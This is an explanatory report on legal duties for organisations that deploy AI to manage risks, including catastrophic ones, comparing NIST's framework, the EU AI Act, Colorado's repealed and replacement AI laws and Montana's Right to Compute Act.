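# Requiring organisations that use AI to manage the risk of catastrophe

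## What it means to require AI users to manage risk

Risk management duties for users of artificial intelligence are legal rules that require an organisation to identify, limit and monitor the harms its AI systems could cause. These duties apply before any harm has occurred, even though it may never occur. They may cover a bank that screens loan applicants with a model, or an electricity company that uses software to balance its grid. Many of these organisations did not build the AI systems they rely on.

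Legislators wrote most of the detailed duties on AI users to address discrimination and injury to individuals, while the few laws that mention catastrophe apply to a handful of large companies that build AI. This division does not obviously make sense, since a dam operator that bought its software from another company can still flood a valley.

The traditional alternative is liability, where someone who suffers harm sues and a court decides who pays. In Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, the law professor Margot Kaminski explains that lawmakers have looked elsewhere because AI harms tend to be systemic and to occur at scale, a claimant may struggle to prove what caused them, and some are still only risks of future harm, which courts handle badly. But she also criticises risk regulation. She thinks it assumes that people will use the technology, and that regulators who rely on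 impact assessments skip the prior question of whether they should. Her objection applies less to a duty that can lead an organisation to decide not to use the system.

### Deployers and developers

A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, whether it bought the system or built it. A developer builds the model or system. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, calls the developer a "provider". That term also covers a company that has someone else build a system and then markets it under its own name, according to the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers under the Act.

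A water company might buy an AI system to set the chlorine dose at a treatment works. The developer knows what data went into the system, how it performed in tests and where it tends to fail, and it controls the updates. The company cannot easily inspect how the system works internally, but it knows how old its sensors are and how many operators are on shift at night, which the developer probably doesn't. The company also decides whether the system may change the dose without a person's approval, and it can switch the system off.

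The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards and guidance, described this split between developers and deployers in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). Developers often don't know how customers will use a system, and deployers may not realise that their use carries risks the developer never considered. The two may also measure risk differently, and the developer may not disclose its method.

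EU legislators gave much the same reason for putting duties on deployers as well as providers. They explained it in the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles. *Recital 93 Notification and information of persons by the deployer* (ai-act-law.eu) says that deployers know the context of use and the people it will affect, so they can spot significant risks that nobody foresaw during development. *Recital 91* (Mishcon de Reya) adds the need to monitor how a system performs in real life, which a developer cannot do in a laboratory.

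A duty on the developer alone would therefore not cover the old sensors, and if the duty fell only on the deployer, the water company would have to assess a machine it cannot inspect. The problem continues after something goes wrong. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop on AI incidents stressed that responders need clear responsibilities across vendors and other partners, and visibility into the deployed system.

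One firm can be both provider and deployer. Under the AI Act, a company "puts into service" a system when it supplies the system for its own use, so a company that builds a tool under its own name and then uses it has both roles. AI laboratories that run their own models internally are in a similar position. According to the law firm Shoosmiths, an organisation that substantially modifies a system and then uses it also takes on both sets of obligations.

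The rules for that change of role are in Article 25 of the Act. In the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system (a system that the law singles out, by its use, for extra duties) in any of three situations:

- it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market;
- it substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk afterwards;
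- it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The last of these is easy to do by accident. Suppose the water company skips the specialist product and adapts a general-purpose AI system to control the dosing. If the new use counts as high-risk, the company takes on all of a provider's obligations, even though it did not train the model. The original provider must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The paragraph that imposes these duties exempts an original provider that clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. A separate paragraph requires providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to settle the sharing of information in a written agreement, which may fill part of the gap.

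### The risk management cycle

Most such duties are based on a routine that organisations already use to manage the risks of fire, fraud and industrial accidents. The organisation identifies what could go wrong, assesses how likely and how bad each risk is, reduces the most important ones, monitors the system in operation, and updates its assessments based on what it finds. A written procedure for this is called a risk management policy.

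At the treatment works, the company might identify the risk that a sensor will drift and cause the system to overdose the supply. It checks old maintenance logs to see how often sensors drift, and works out how many households would receive the water before anyone noticed. It then installs a second sensor and a limit on the dose that the software cannot override. Operators log each time the limit cuts in. If that happens weekly when the company expected it once a year, the assessment was wrong and the company has to redo it.

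NIST's framework is the best-known version of the routine for AI, and it arranges the work under four functions.

The Govern function covers the organisation itself and applies throughout the other functions. Senior executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and staff receive training. The organisation keeps an inventory of its AI systems and a contingency plan for the failure of high-risk systems it bought from others.

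In the Map stage, the organisation establishes what the system is for, who will use it, whom it could affect, and the likelihood and magnitude of each impact. By the end, it should know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

In the Measure stage, organisations test their AI systems before deployment and regularly during operation. They start with the most significant risks from the mapping stage and write down any risk they will not or cannot measure. The tests should resemble the conditions of actual use, and NIST wants evidence that a system can fail safely when someone uses it beyond its knowledge limits.

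Under Manage, the organisation can mitigate a risk, transfer it (by insurance, for instance), avoid it or accept it, and it records whatever risk remains. Someone must have the means and the responsibility to disengage or deactivate a system whose behaviour is inconsistent with its intended use.

NIST did not intend the functions as a checklist or a fixed sequence, and an organisation may pick only the parts that suit it, which is a weakness where harms could be severe. Under the framework, organisations should safely halt development and deployment where severe harms are occurring or "catastrophic risks are present", until they can manage the risk. This partly answers Kaminski's objection. But NIST does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable, and where no law or industry guideline sets a level, it asks each organisation to set a reasonable one of its own. A water company can sensibly decide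 how much downtime to accept, but it is a worse judge of how much risk of poisoning a town is acceptable, because most of the loss would fall on other people and could exceed what the company is able to pay.

The workshop participants cited by MeriTalk warned that automated attacks and failures of AI agents (systems that take actions on their own) may unfold faster than people can respond. A quarterly review does little to stop a failure that is over in minutes, so most of the protection for such systems has to come from limits set in advance.

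NIST's framework is voluntary, but legislators can give it legal effect. They can require a deployer's policy to take account of the framework, as those in Colorado and Montana did, or they can offer a safe harbour, which treats a firm as compliant, or presumes it careful, if it follows a named standard. Such laws also tend to name ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for the management systems organisations use to govern their AI. Outside auditors can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, but NIST's framework has no equivalent certificate.

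Borrowing a standard saves legislators from writing technical detail into a statute, but it also lets whoever edits the standard change part of the law's content. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the framework's home page, says that version 1.0 is under revision. It also announces an April 2026 concept note for a companion profile on critical infrastructure (facilities such as power grids and water works, whose failure would endanger the public). Some of the revision follows political instructions. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) notes in its online edition that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion; and climate change. If a state law points to the latest version of the framework, edits like these can change the standard the law applies to deployers without a vote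 in the state's legislature.

### Risk, uncertainty and catastrophe

Both the AI Act and NIST's framework define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, which gives the expected loss:

expected loss = probability × size of the harm

A 1 in 100 chance of losing £10,000 and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of losing £100 million both have an expected loss of £100. Few people would treat the two alike, and neither definition requires this, because neither specifies that the probability of a loss should be multiplied by its size.

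Any such calculation needs a probability to start from. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases where someone can measure the chances and "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can. A motor insurer with records of a million drivers deals in risk, because it can predict fairly accurately what share of them will crash next year, though not which ones. A school-leaver choosing a trade faces uncertainty about whether the trade will still exist in thirty years. She may have a strong hunch, but she can't work out the probability from past cases.

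People have since come to use "risk" and "uncertainty" interchangeably in everyday speech. John Kay writes in a piece for SUERF, a European forum on money and finance, that this has led to confusion and policy errors, an argument he makes with his co-author Mervyn King. The same usage appears in AI law. The AI Act's list of definitions includes "risk" but not "uncertainty".

The water company faces both. It can estimate how often its sensors drift because it has years of logs, but it has no record of what its dosing software does when an intruder feeds it false readings and a second AI system, at the pumping station, reacts to the result. If a rule requires the company to estimate the likelihood of each harm, the first estimate will be real and the second nearly invented. NIST concedes part of this, noting that being unable to measure a risk does not mean it is high or low. The available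 decision rules disagree on what a regulator should do when the probability is missing.

Severity is also hard to define because "catastrophic" has no single legal meaning, so an accident that is catastrophic under one statute can have no special status under another. NIST's stopping rule uses the word without attaching a number to it. The AI Act uses the terms "serious incident" and "systemic risk". A serious incident has already happened, and one death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure is enough to qualify. Systemic risk is a prospect of large-scale harm, and the Act ties it to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A disaster at the treatment works caused by a narrow dosing program would therefore fall outside it, however many people it killed. California, New York and Illinois chose numerical thresholds instead. Legislators write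 each definition to trigger a particular duty, such as an incident report or a safety plan, and they have had no reason to make the definitions agree.

### The six parts of a duty

Any legal duty to manage AI risk can be broken into six parts, and most disputes about such laws concern one or two of them.

1. Whom the duty binds. It may be deployers, developers or both. Some legislators have gone further: MultiState's *AI Policy Defined*, from a firm that tracks state legislation, describes an early Virginia bill that covered "integrators", who build someone else's AI into software they sell, and a Texas bill that covered "distributors". Neither category had reached enacted law when the firm wrote.
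2. What triggers it. The trigger is usually a use, such as hiring or running a power grid, plus some test of how much the AI contributes. Small differences in wording matter a great deal here. MultiState compares a Massachusetts bill, under which AI need only "materially influence" a decision, with a Maryland proposal that required it to be the "principal basis". A CV-scoring tool that a recruiter consults alongside an interview could easily meet the first test and fail the second.
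3. Which harms count. A policy that addresses only discrimination can be complete in law and never mention an explosion.
4. What the organisation must do. The demand can range from writing a policy to running tests, assigning human oversight or shutting a system down.
5. Who checks. It may be the organisation itself, an outside auditor or a public authority, and they may look routinely or only after a complaint.
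6. What follows a breach. Possible consequences include a fine, a court order, an obligation to stop using the system, or nothing at all.

On its own, NIST's framework provides a great deal under the fourth heading and almost nothing under the others. Nobody is required to follow it, no authority checks whether anyone does, and there is no penalty for ignoring it. A legislature that adopts the framework still has to write the other five parts.

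## Colorado: a broad duty repealed before it took effect

Colorado's legislators specified all six parts in 2024. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), often called the Colorado AI Act, required companies that used AI to help make important decisions about people to run a risk management programme for that use. Bloomberg Government, in *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), called it the broadest law any state had enacted on how businesses use AI in such decisions. In 2026 the legislature voted to replace it, before anyone had enforced any part of it.

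### What deployers had to do

The act applied to anyone doing business in Colorado who used a high-risk system, meaning an AI system that made a consequential decision (a phrase Montana's legislators later borrowed) or was a "substantial factor" in making one. A decision was consequential if it significantly affected whether, or on what terms, a Colorado resident could get education, work, a loan, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or legal help. The threshold for a substantial factor was low, since an AI output only had to assist in the decision and be able to alter the outcome.

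The act required deployers to use "reasonable care" to protect these residents from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Reasonable care is the usual standard in negligence cases, where a court decides after the event what a sensible person would have done. A company can't be sure beforehand that it has met this standard, so the legislators added a presumption. If a deployer carried out the act's specific duties and followed any rules the attorney general wrote, the courts would presume it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise.

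The specific duties were these:

- The deployer had to adopt a risk management policy and programme. This set out the principles, processes and staff it would use to identify, document and mitigate the risks, and the deployer had to keep it up to date for as long as it used the system.
- It had to complete an impact assessment for each system, repeat it at least once a year, and do another within 90 days of any substantial modification becoming available.
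- Once a year it had to review each system to make sure that it was not causing discrimination.
- It had to tell people before a decision that AI would play a part. Anyone it turned down could ask it to correct wrong data, and could usually appeal.
- It had to publish a statement on its website about the types of high-risk system it used and how it managed their risks.
- If it discovered that a system had caused discrimination, it had to notify the attorney general within 90 days.

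The attorney general could also require the deployer to produce the policy and the assessments within 90 days.

The act required a deployer's policy to be reasonable in light of the guidance in NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent; the deployer's size and complexity; the nature and scope of its systems, including their intended uses; and the sensitivity and volume of the data. A hospital chain running a dozen tools on medical records would therefore have had to do more than a letting agency with one tenant-scoring tool. The act gave no weights for these factors, so a company between those two would have had to guess how much was enough.

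The law let deployers with fewer than 50 full-time staff skip the policy, the impact assessments and the website statement if they did not train the system on their own data, kept to the uses the developer had disclosed, and passed on to consumers any comparable impact assessment the developer had given them. They still owed reasonable care and had to send the notices and report any discrimination they discovered.

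The act also had a narrow safe harbour. A company facing enforcement had a defence if it could prove both that it had discovered and cured the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and that it was "otherwise in compliance" with a recognised framework. The act listed NIST's framework "and" ISO/IEC 42001, so a company relying on those two apparently had to follow both, though it could instead choose another framework about as strict as the act.

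### A hiring tool at a company of 300 people

Suppose the act had taken effect as written, and a furniture maker with 300 employees had bought a tool that scores job applications from 1 to 100, and its recruiters had interviewed the highest scorers. The tool would have been high-risk because the score assists in an employment decision and can alter it. The company would have been too large for the small-deployer exemption.

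The company starts with the vendor, which has to supply a summary of the training data, the tool's known limitations, an account of how it tested for discrimination, and instructions for monitoring. The company then writes its policy, and a few pages might be reasonable for one tool and 300 staff. The head of personnel might run the process, an analyst might compare scores across groups every quarter, and recruiters might have to read a sample of the low-scoring applications. The act prescribes none of these measures, so the company has to judge what is enough.

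In the impact assessment, the company describes the tool's purpose and benefits, the risks of discrimination and what it has done about them, and the kinds of data the tool uses and the outputs it produces. It also states the metrics it uses to judge the tool, the tool's known limitations, what it tells applicants, and how it monitors the tool in use. If it has customised the tool with records of its own past hires, it describes that data too.

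The company must tell every applicant about the tool before it decides. It must give rejected applicants the principal reasons, including how much and in what way the tool contributed, what type of data it processed and where the data came from. Rejected applicants can correct errors and appeal, to a human where technically feasible. If 800 people apply for 40 jobs in a year, the company must send 800 notices and 760 explanations.

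A year later the company repeats the assessment and carries out its annual review. The analyst finds that the tool marks down applicants with employment gaps, which removes many more women than men. If this amounts to unlawful discrimination, the company must notify the attorney general within 90 days of the discovery. It can change the scoring, and it may have a defence because its own review found the problem. It must also keep every assessment until three years after it stops using the tool.

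When the vendor releases a new version, the company needs an extra assessment only if the change was deliberate and creates a new foreseeable risk of discrimination, so a routine bug fix wouldn't require one.

### The only harm that counted

The duty of care, the policy, the annual review and the report to the attorney general all concerned algorithmic discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of characteristics such as age, disability, race, religion or sex. The fullest deployer duty in US state law therefore did not address catastrophe or ordinary accidents.

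The water company from the previous section would probably have had no duties under the act for its dosing software, because setting a chlorine dose is not a decision about a particular resident's access to anything. Even for systems the act covered, its duties had little to do with physical harm. A hospital might have let an AI system decide which patients got intensive-care beds, and the system might have made the same fatal mistakes with patients of every race, sex and age. The hospital would have had to list the system's known limitations in its impact assessment, but it could have left them out of its risk management policy. The act mentioned danger to life only in exceptions to deployers' duties. A company could refuse an appeal if the delay might endanger the consumer, and nothing in the act restricted emergency steps to protect someone's physical safety.

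Much of the programme would work for physical harm if legislators changed the definition of the harm it covers. A water treatment works should also have a policy, an assessment before use and a named person in charge. But the allowances for small companies would be a mistake. Headcount is a fair guide to how much discrimination an employer could cause, because larger employers usually turn down more people, but a dam with thirty staff can flood a town. The defence for companies that find and cure a violation would also suit physical harm poorly, because a company can't reverse a flood the way it can reconsider a rejected applicant.

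### How the act fell

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with reservations. In a letter quoted by the National Law Review, he urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. They could not settle on how to do so and, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, agreed only to delay it until 30 June 2026. In March 2026 Polis released a framework for a rewrite. Bloomberg Government reported that the framework replaced bias audits and detailed mitigation plans with notices to consumers.

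On 9 April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *xAI v. Weiser*, lists six constitutional claims under the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, the Due Process Clause and the Equal Protection Clause. The US Justice Department asked to join on xAI's side on 24 April, and the judge agreed the same day. Bloomberg Government described this as the Trump administration's first use of litigation to limit state regulation of AI.

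Also on 24 April, the parties jointly asked the court to suspend the case, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed three days later. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars Weiser from starting enforcement or an investigation over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction (a temporary ban on enforcement while a case continues). The order covers SB 24-205 and any replacement enacted in the same legislative session. Chung found that suspending the case would save the parties and the court effort and harm nobody. He did not rule on whether the act was constitutional.

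An order binding only the attorney general was enough to suspend every duty in the act, because no one else could enforce it and individuals had no right to sue for a breach.

Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported broad bipartisan support for it. Senator Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the 2024 act, also sponsored the bill that repealed it.

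Polis signed the repeal before the old act's start date, but most of SB 26-189, including the repeal, takes effect only on 1 January 2027. Read literally, the two acts left the old duties in force from 30 June to the end of 2026. This had no practical effect. Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce the original act over the summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, and the court order barred him from enforcing it. The safest description of the 2024 act is "never implemented", the phrase used in *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), an opinion column for a privacy professionals' association.

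### Cost, vagueness and speech

Polis and the technology industry worried from the beginning that the act would inhibit innovation, partly because of the cost of compliance. For an employer like the furniture maker, the policy and the assessments would have cost about the same whether 80 people applied or 8,000, so the burden would have been greatest for companies just above the 50-employee threshold. The cost of notices and appeals would have risen with the number of applicants, though software could have sent most of the notices.

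Estimating the total would require counting the companies covered, then multiplying by the hours each duty takes and the cost of an hour. The number of companies alone is hard to estimate, because it depends on how many everyday tools are "capable of altering" a decision. Writing about the new law for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) also complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that Colorado's Department of Law had given no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost businesses. The only cost figure in the new statute is for the state itself: $46,190 for the Department of Law in 2026–27, assuming the work needs an extra 0.4 of a full-time post.

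Defenders of the 2024 act can reply that several provisions would have kept costs down. One policy could cover all of a deployer's systems, and one assessment could cover a group of comparable systems. An assessment done for another law counted if it was reasonably similar. Developers had to supply much of the information. An estimate that assumes a fresh assessment for every tool would therefore be too high, though compliance may still have been expensive.

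xAI's complaint of vagueness has some support in the text. A company could not tell from the act how large a difference in scores between groups it had to investigate, or how thorough a policy had to be at its size. The legislators had given the attorney general power to settle such points by rule, and the presumption of reasonable care was a further protection, though a company would still have needed to know what a reasonable policy was in order to earn it.

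The speech claim was mainly about developers. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, xAI argued that the act would force developers to abandon objective truth-seeking and promote Colorado's views on contested topics such as racial justice. That argument fits poorly with deployers' duties. A letter explaining a rejection is compelled speech in a sense, but federal law already requires lenders to notify people they refuse credit. The act also disclaimed any obligation that would adversely affect First Amendment rights, which helps the state's case a little, although a court would look at what the duties did in practice.

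The federal government's argument applied more directly to deployers. The Justice Department (2026) objected that the act made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcome between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to advance "diversity". It added in its complaint that deployers would feel pressure to adjust their systems until the disparities disappeared, even if no court had found them unlawful. At the furniture maker, the analyst can't check for discrimination without sorting applicants by sex or race, and the easiest way to close a gap in scores might be to raise one group's scores.

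The definition covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact, so the company had no duty to equalise scores as such and could respond by dropping a poor criterion such as employment gaps. But a cautious company might well have done more than the act required. The exemption for widening an applicant pool "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination" is harder to defend, because it explicitly treats one purpose more leniently than others. No court has decided any of these points.

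Supporters could still cite Kaminski's point about the difficulty of proof. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, not the other 759, while the employer can see the pattern if it is required to look.

### What the replacement keeps and drops

SB 26-189 replaces the category of high-risk AI with "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that processes personal data to produce outputs such as scores or rankings. The act applies when a deployer uses this technology to "materially influence" a consequential decision, which means the output must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome. The list of consequential decisions is much the same as in the earlier act, but without legal services. For the furniture maker, the two acts compare as follows.

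| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | None |
| Risk management policy | Yes | None |
| Impact assessment | On deployment, then yearly and after substantial modifications | None |
| Notice before a decision | Direct to the applicant where possible, with a description of the tool | Yes, but a prominent public notice is enough |
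| After a rejection | Reasons, data used, correction and appeal, with human review if technically feasible | Within 30 days, a plain account of the decision and the tool's role; correction and, where commercially reasonable, human review on request |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovery | None |
| Records | Impact assessments, until three years after final use | Proof of compliance, for three years after each decision |
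| Escape from penalties | Find and cure the violation, and follow a recognised framework | Cure within 60 days of a notice, where the attorney general thinks a cure possible |

The new act does not mention NIST or ISO and has no exemption based on headcount. The attorney general need not offer the 60-day cure period for knowing or repeated violations, and the cure provision expires in 2030.

Developers still have to tell deployers about a tool's known limitations and risks and how to monitor it, but deployers have no general duty under the act to respond to this information. The furniture maker could send the required notices, file the vendor's warnings without acting on them, and still comply in full.

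The legislators dropped the duty to look for discrimination and instead clarified who is liable for it. When someone sues under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws, the court divides fault between developer and deployer by their share in the violation. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as the developer intended. A contract that shifts one party's liability for its own discrimination onto the other is generally void. Together with the explanation letters, these rules make lawsuits more practical for people who know that a decision went against them. They would help less with a disaster, because the explanation would come after the damage.

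In the same session, Colorado's legislators imposed one duty concerned with death. Operators of conversational AI services must have protocols for responding to users who may harm themselves, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026). This duty also concerns injury to individuals.

### Rules and litigation at the end of 2026

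The attorney general had to adopt rules on the rejection notices and consumer rights by 1 January 2027. His office proposed rules on 11 August 2026, issued an interim draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page.

Most of the argument was about when a tool "materially influences" a decision. As National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) explains for employers, the interim draft presumed that a tool influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its score or ranking and the decision matched it, unless the employer could show otherwise. The furniture maker would come under the presumption even if a manager had interviewed every candidate and read every file. The presumption would also apply if the company hired through a staffing firm that used the tool on its behalf.

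Crenshaw wanted a narrower presumption and at least twelve months to comply. The Department had offered only an assurance that the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw pointed out that this was not binding. By contrast, the privacy organisation EPIC, with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, asked for stronger rules. The Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that consumer advocates at the hearing warned against changes that would weaken people's rights.

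The Department adopted final rules in November. They expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection and specify when a company may refuse a human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*. According to the law firm Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the attorney general still had to issue a formal opinion and file the rules with the Secretary of State, and the rules become final twenty days after publication. Rules published after 12 December would not be final by the act's start date.

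Adoption also gave xAI 28 days to ask for an injunction in its lawsuit and, if necessary, amend its complaint, which puts the deadline in December. It would have to rewrite much of the complaint, since the duty of care and the diversity exemption it attacked are both gone. Moore & Van Allen note that xAI may not file, and the court's order does not cover that possibility. If xAI does file and the court rules in January, Weiser cannot pursue any breach of the new act from its first day until two weeks after the ruling.

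## Montana and California: AI that runs critical infrastructure

The water company whose dosing software fell outside Colorado's act would be more likely to come under Montana's. In April 2025 Montana's legislators placed a duty on organisations that let AI control critical infrastructure. The duty is not limited to discrimination, but it is only one sentence long and requires much less than its sponsor first proposed. In 2025 and 2026 California's legislators considered but did not pass two stricter bills that would have required people to approve an AI system's proposed actions.

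### What Montana's legislators took out

Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator, introduced the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025). As introduced, the bill applied wherever an AI system controlled a critical facility "in whole or in part". The deployer had to be able to disable the system's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. It also needed a fallback mechanism and a plan for running the facility without the AI, which it had to test and to review every year.

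Suppose a Montana power company uses AI to balance its grid, keeping generation equal to demand from moment to moment. Under the bill as introduced, the company would have needed a way to take the AI off the controls, plus enough staff and conventional software to run the grid afterwards. It would also have had to rehearse the switch. Rehearsing may have been the most valuable requirement, because operators who have not balanced a grid themselves for three years may no longer be able to. Shutting down the AI while it is correcting a fault can also cause a blackout, and the bill required deployers to take such disruption into account.

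Governor Greg Gianforte signed a much weaker text on 16 April 2025, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025).

| | As introduced | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems covered | Any that control a critical facility, in whole or in part | Only "critical" ones, which make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in one |
| Shutdown | Ability to disable the AI and return to human control | None |
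| Fallback | A mechanism and a plan for operating without the AI | None |
| Risk management policy | Implement it, test it and review it every year | Develop it after deploying the system |
| Standards | None named | Consider NIST's framework, an ISO standard or another recognised framework |
| Federal plans | No provision | A plan prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance |

Because the wording changed from "implement" to "develop", a company that writes a reasonable policy and never uses it has arguably done everything the Act requires.

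The timing is also odd, because the deployer writes its policy "after deploying the system" and has no deadline. The power company could connect the AI to its grid in January and start writing the policy in December, after running an unfamiliar system for most of a year without one. This also fits badly with NIST's framework, which calls for testing before deployment.

One of the standards in the Act, "ISO/IEC 4200", does not appear to exist. It is apparently a slip for ISO/IEC 42001, and the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) repeats it. The mistake probably makes no practical difference, because a deployer may use any other nationally or internationally recognised framework for AI risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 ought to qualify.

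The sentence on federal plans could matter more, because the legislators did not specify which federal requirements they meant or whether the plan has to deal with AI. A court would probably expect some connection to AI. Still, a company could argue that an emergency plan it wrote for a federal regulator is enough, even if it wrote the plan before it owned any AI.

No official receives the policy or has to read it, and the Act sets no penalty for a deployer that never writes one. Someone injured in a blackout might use the lack of a policy as evidence of carelessness in an ordinary negligence claim, but the Act does not provide for this.

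The Act also doesn't specify which harms the policy must address. In one way this improves on Colorado's act, because a policy about explosions or poisoned water seems to be just what the duty calls for. But a company could also write mainly about data loss and staff training, and nobody has the job of checking whether that is "reasonable" for a power station.

### Whether an AI that balances a grid is covered

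Whether the power company needs a policy would depend on several definitions. The facility must fall into one of the 22 categories on an existing statutory list of critical infrastructure. According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), these include power plants, water systems and telecommunications networks. The software must also be "machine learning-based", so the Act would not cover a conventional program that balances the grid with fixed equations, however much damage it could do.

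The word "critical" is hard to interpret in Montana's law. The law defines a critical AI system as one designed and deployed to make, or be a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision". Montana's legislators took that phrase from Colorado's law but left out Colorado's list of decisions and did not define the phrase themselves.

A decision to cut power to half a city is consequential in ordinary English but not in Colorado's sense, because it does not settle whether any particular person gets a job or a loan. A court should prefer the ordinary meaning. The systems that score job applicants do not control power stations, so under Colorado's meaning the duty would apply to almost nothing. Another part of the Act gives the ordinary meaning some support. Its list of public interests that can justify restrictions on computing includes making sure that a facility "controlled by an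 artificial intelligence system" develops a policy, and it does not describe the AI as "critical".

Even on the ordinary meaning, the power company could argue that an exclusion applies. A system intended to perform "a narrow procedural task" is exempt, and a lawyer might describe holding the grid's frequency steady that way. Preparatory tasks are also exempt, so an AI that only forecasts tomorrow's demand for a human dispatcher would probably be exempt, although a bad forecast can cause the same blackout.

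A third exclusion covers technology that communicates in natural language to inform users or make recommendations, if it is subject to an acceptable use policy that prohibits unlawful content. The legislators were presumably thinking of chatbots, but the exclusion also seems to cover a control-room assistant that tells a dispatcher which lines to switch. It should not apply to an AI agent that operates the switches itself, because that agent does more than communicate.

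An AI that directly balances the grid is probably covered, but the forecasting and advisory tools around it probably aren't. The company can't be certain of either, and since no authority checks, it has little reason to pay a lawyer to find out.

### A safety duty inside a right to compute

Most of the Act restricts the government. Any limit it places on the lawful private ownership or use of "computational resources", from hardware to algorithms, must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. MultiState identifies this as strict scrutiny, the test American courts generally reserve for restrictions on fundamental rights such as free speech. The government bears the burden of proof, which is usually very hard to meet.

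A duty on companies that use AI itself limits how they use computers. The drafters dealt with this by listing the interests that count as compelling. The list begins with the risk management policy for infrastructure and includes tackling fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and abating nuisances from data centres.

In the introduced bill, the first item on the list was ensuring that AI-controlled facilities "can be shut down" and returned to human control. Legislators removed shutdown from the list when they removed the shutdown duty. If a state agency with general safety powers now ordered the power company to install an off switch, the agency could still argue that the interest is compelling, because the list is not exhaustive. But it would also have to show that no less restrictive measure would be enough, and the company could reply that the legislature had already chosen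 one, namely a policy. The amendment therefore dropped the requirement and also made it harder for an agency or a county to bring back. The legislature could restore it by amending the Act.

Zolnikov's case for the law is mainly about overregulation. MultiState quotes him as saying, "Most states are going in the wrong direction because of fear-mongering." He had already sponsored a 2023 law protecting Bitcoin miners from discriminatory rules. The Act's preamble acknowledges that technology industry leaders see high risks to public health and safety in some uses of powerful computers, but it expresses at least as much concern about far-reaching government restrictions.

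Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, gives a fuller defence in the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025). He argues that governments should punish harmful conduct and leave general-purpose tools alone, because existing laws already prohibit nearly all harmful uses of AI. He also argues that small firms need assurance that nobody will ban their code or chips merely for being new or powerful. He accepts a targeted duty for critical infrastructure, and likes the reference to outside standards because the guidance can improve without the legislature rewriting the statute.

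Punishing conduct afterwards is a reasonable policy for fraud, where a court can often make the offender repay the victim. It works less well for a failed dam, because the operator could not pay for the damage. Barkley would point to the infrastructure duty, which he describes as an obligation to "maintain" a policy whenever AI helps operate a critical facility. The enacted duty is weaker than that, both in what it requires and in when it applies. His argument would fit the introduced bill better, because requiring an off switch does not restrict anyone's freedom to build or own a computer.

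Legislators elsewhere have shown more interest in the right than in the duty. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for conservative state legislators, adopted one in August 2025 that closely follows Montana's structure, according to Barkley. Ohio legislators introduced a bill that paired the right with risk management for infrastructure. Arizona enacted a much narrower law, which stops local governments from restricting computing in people's homes.

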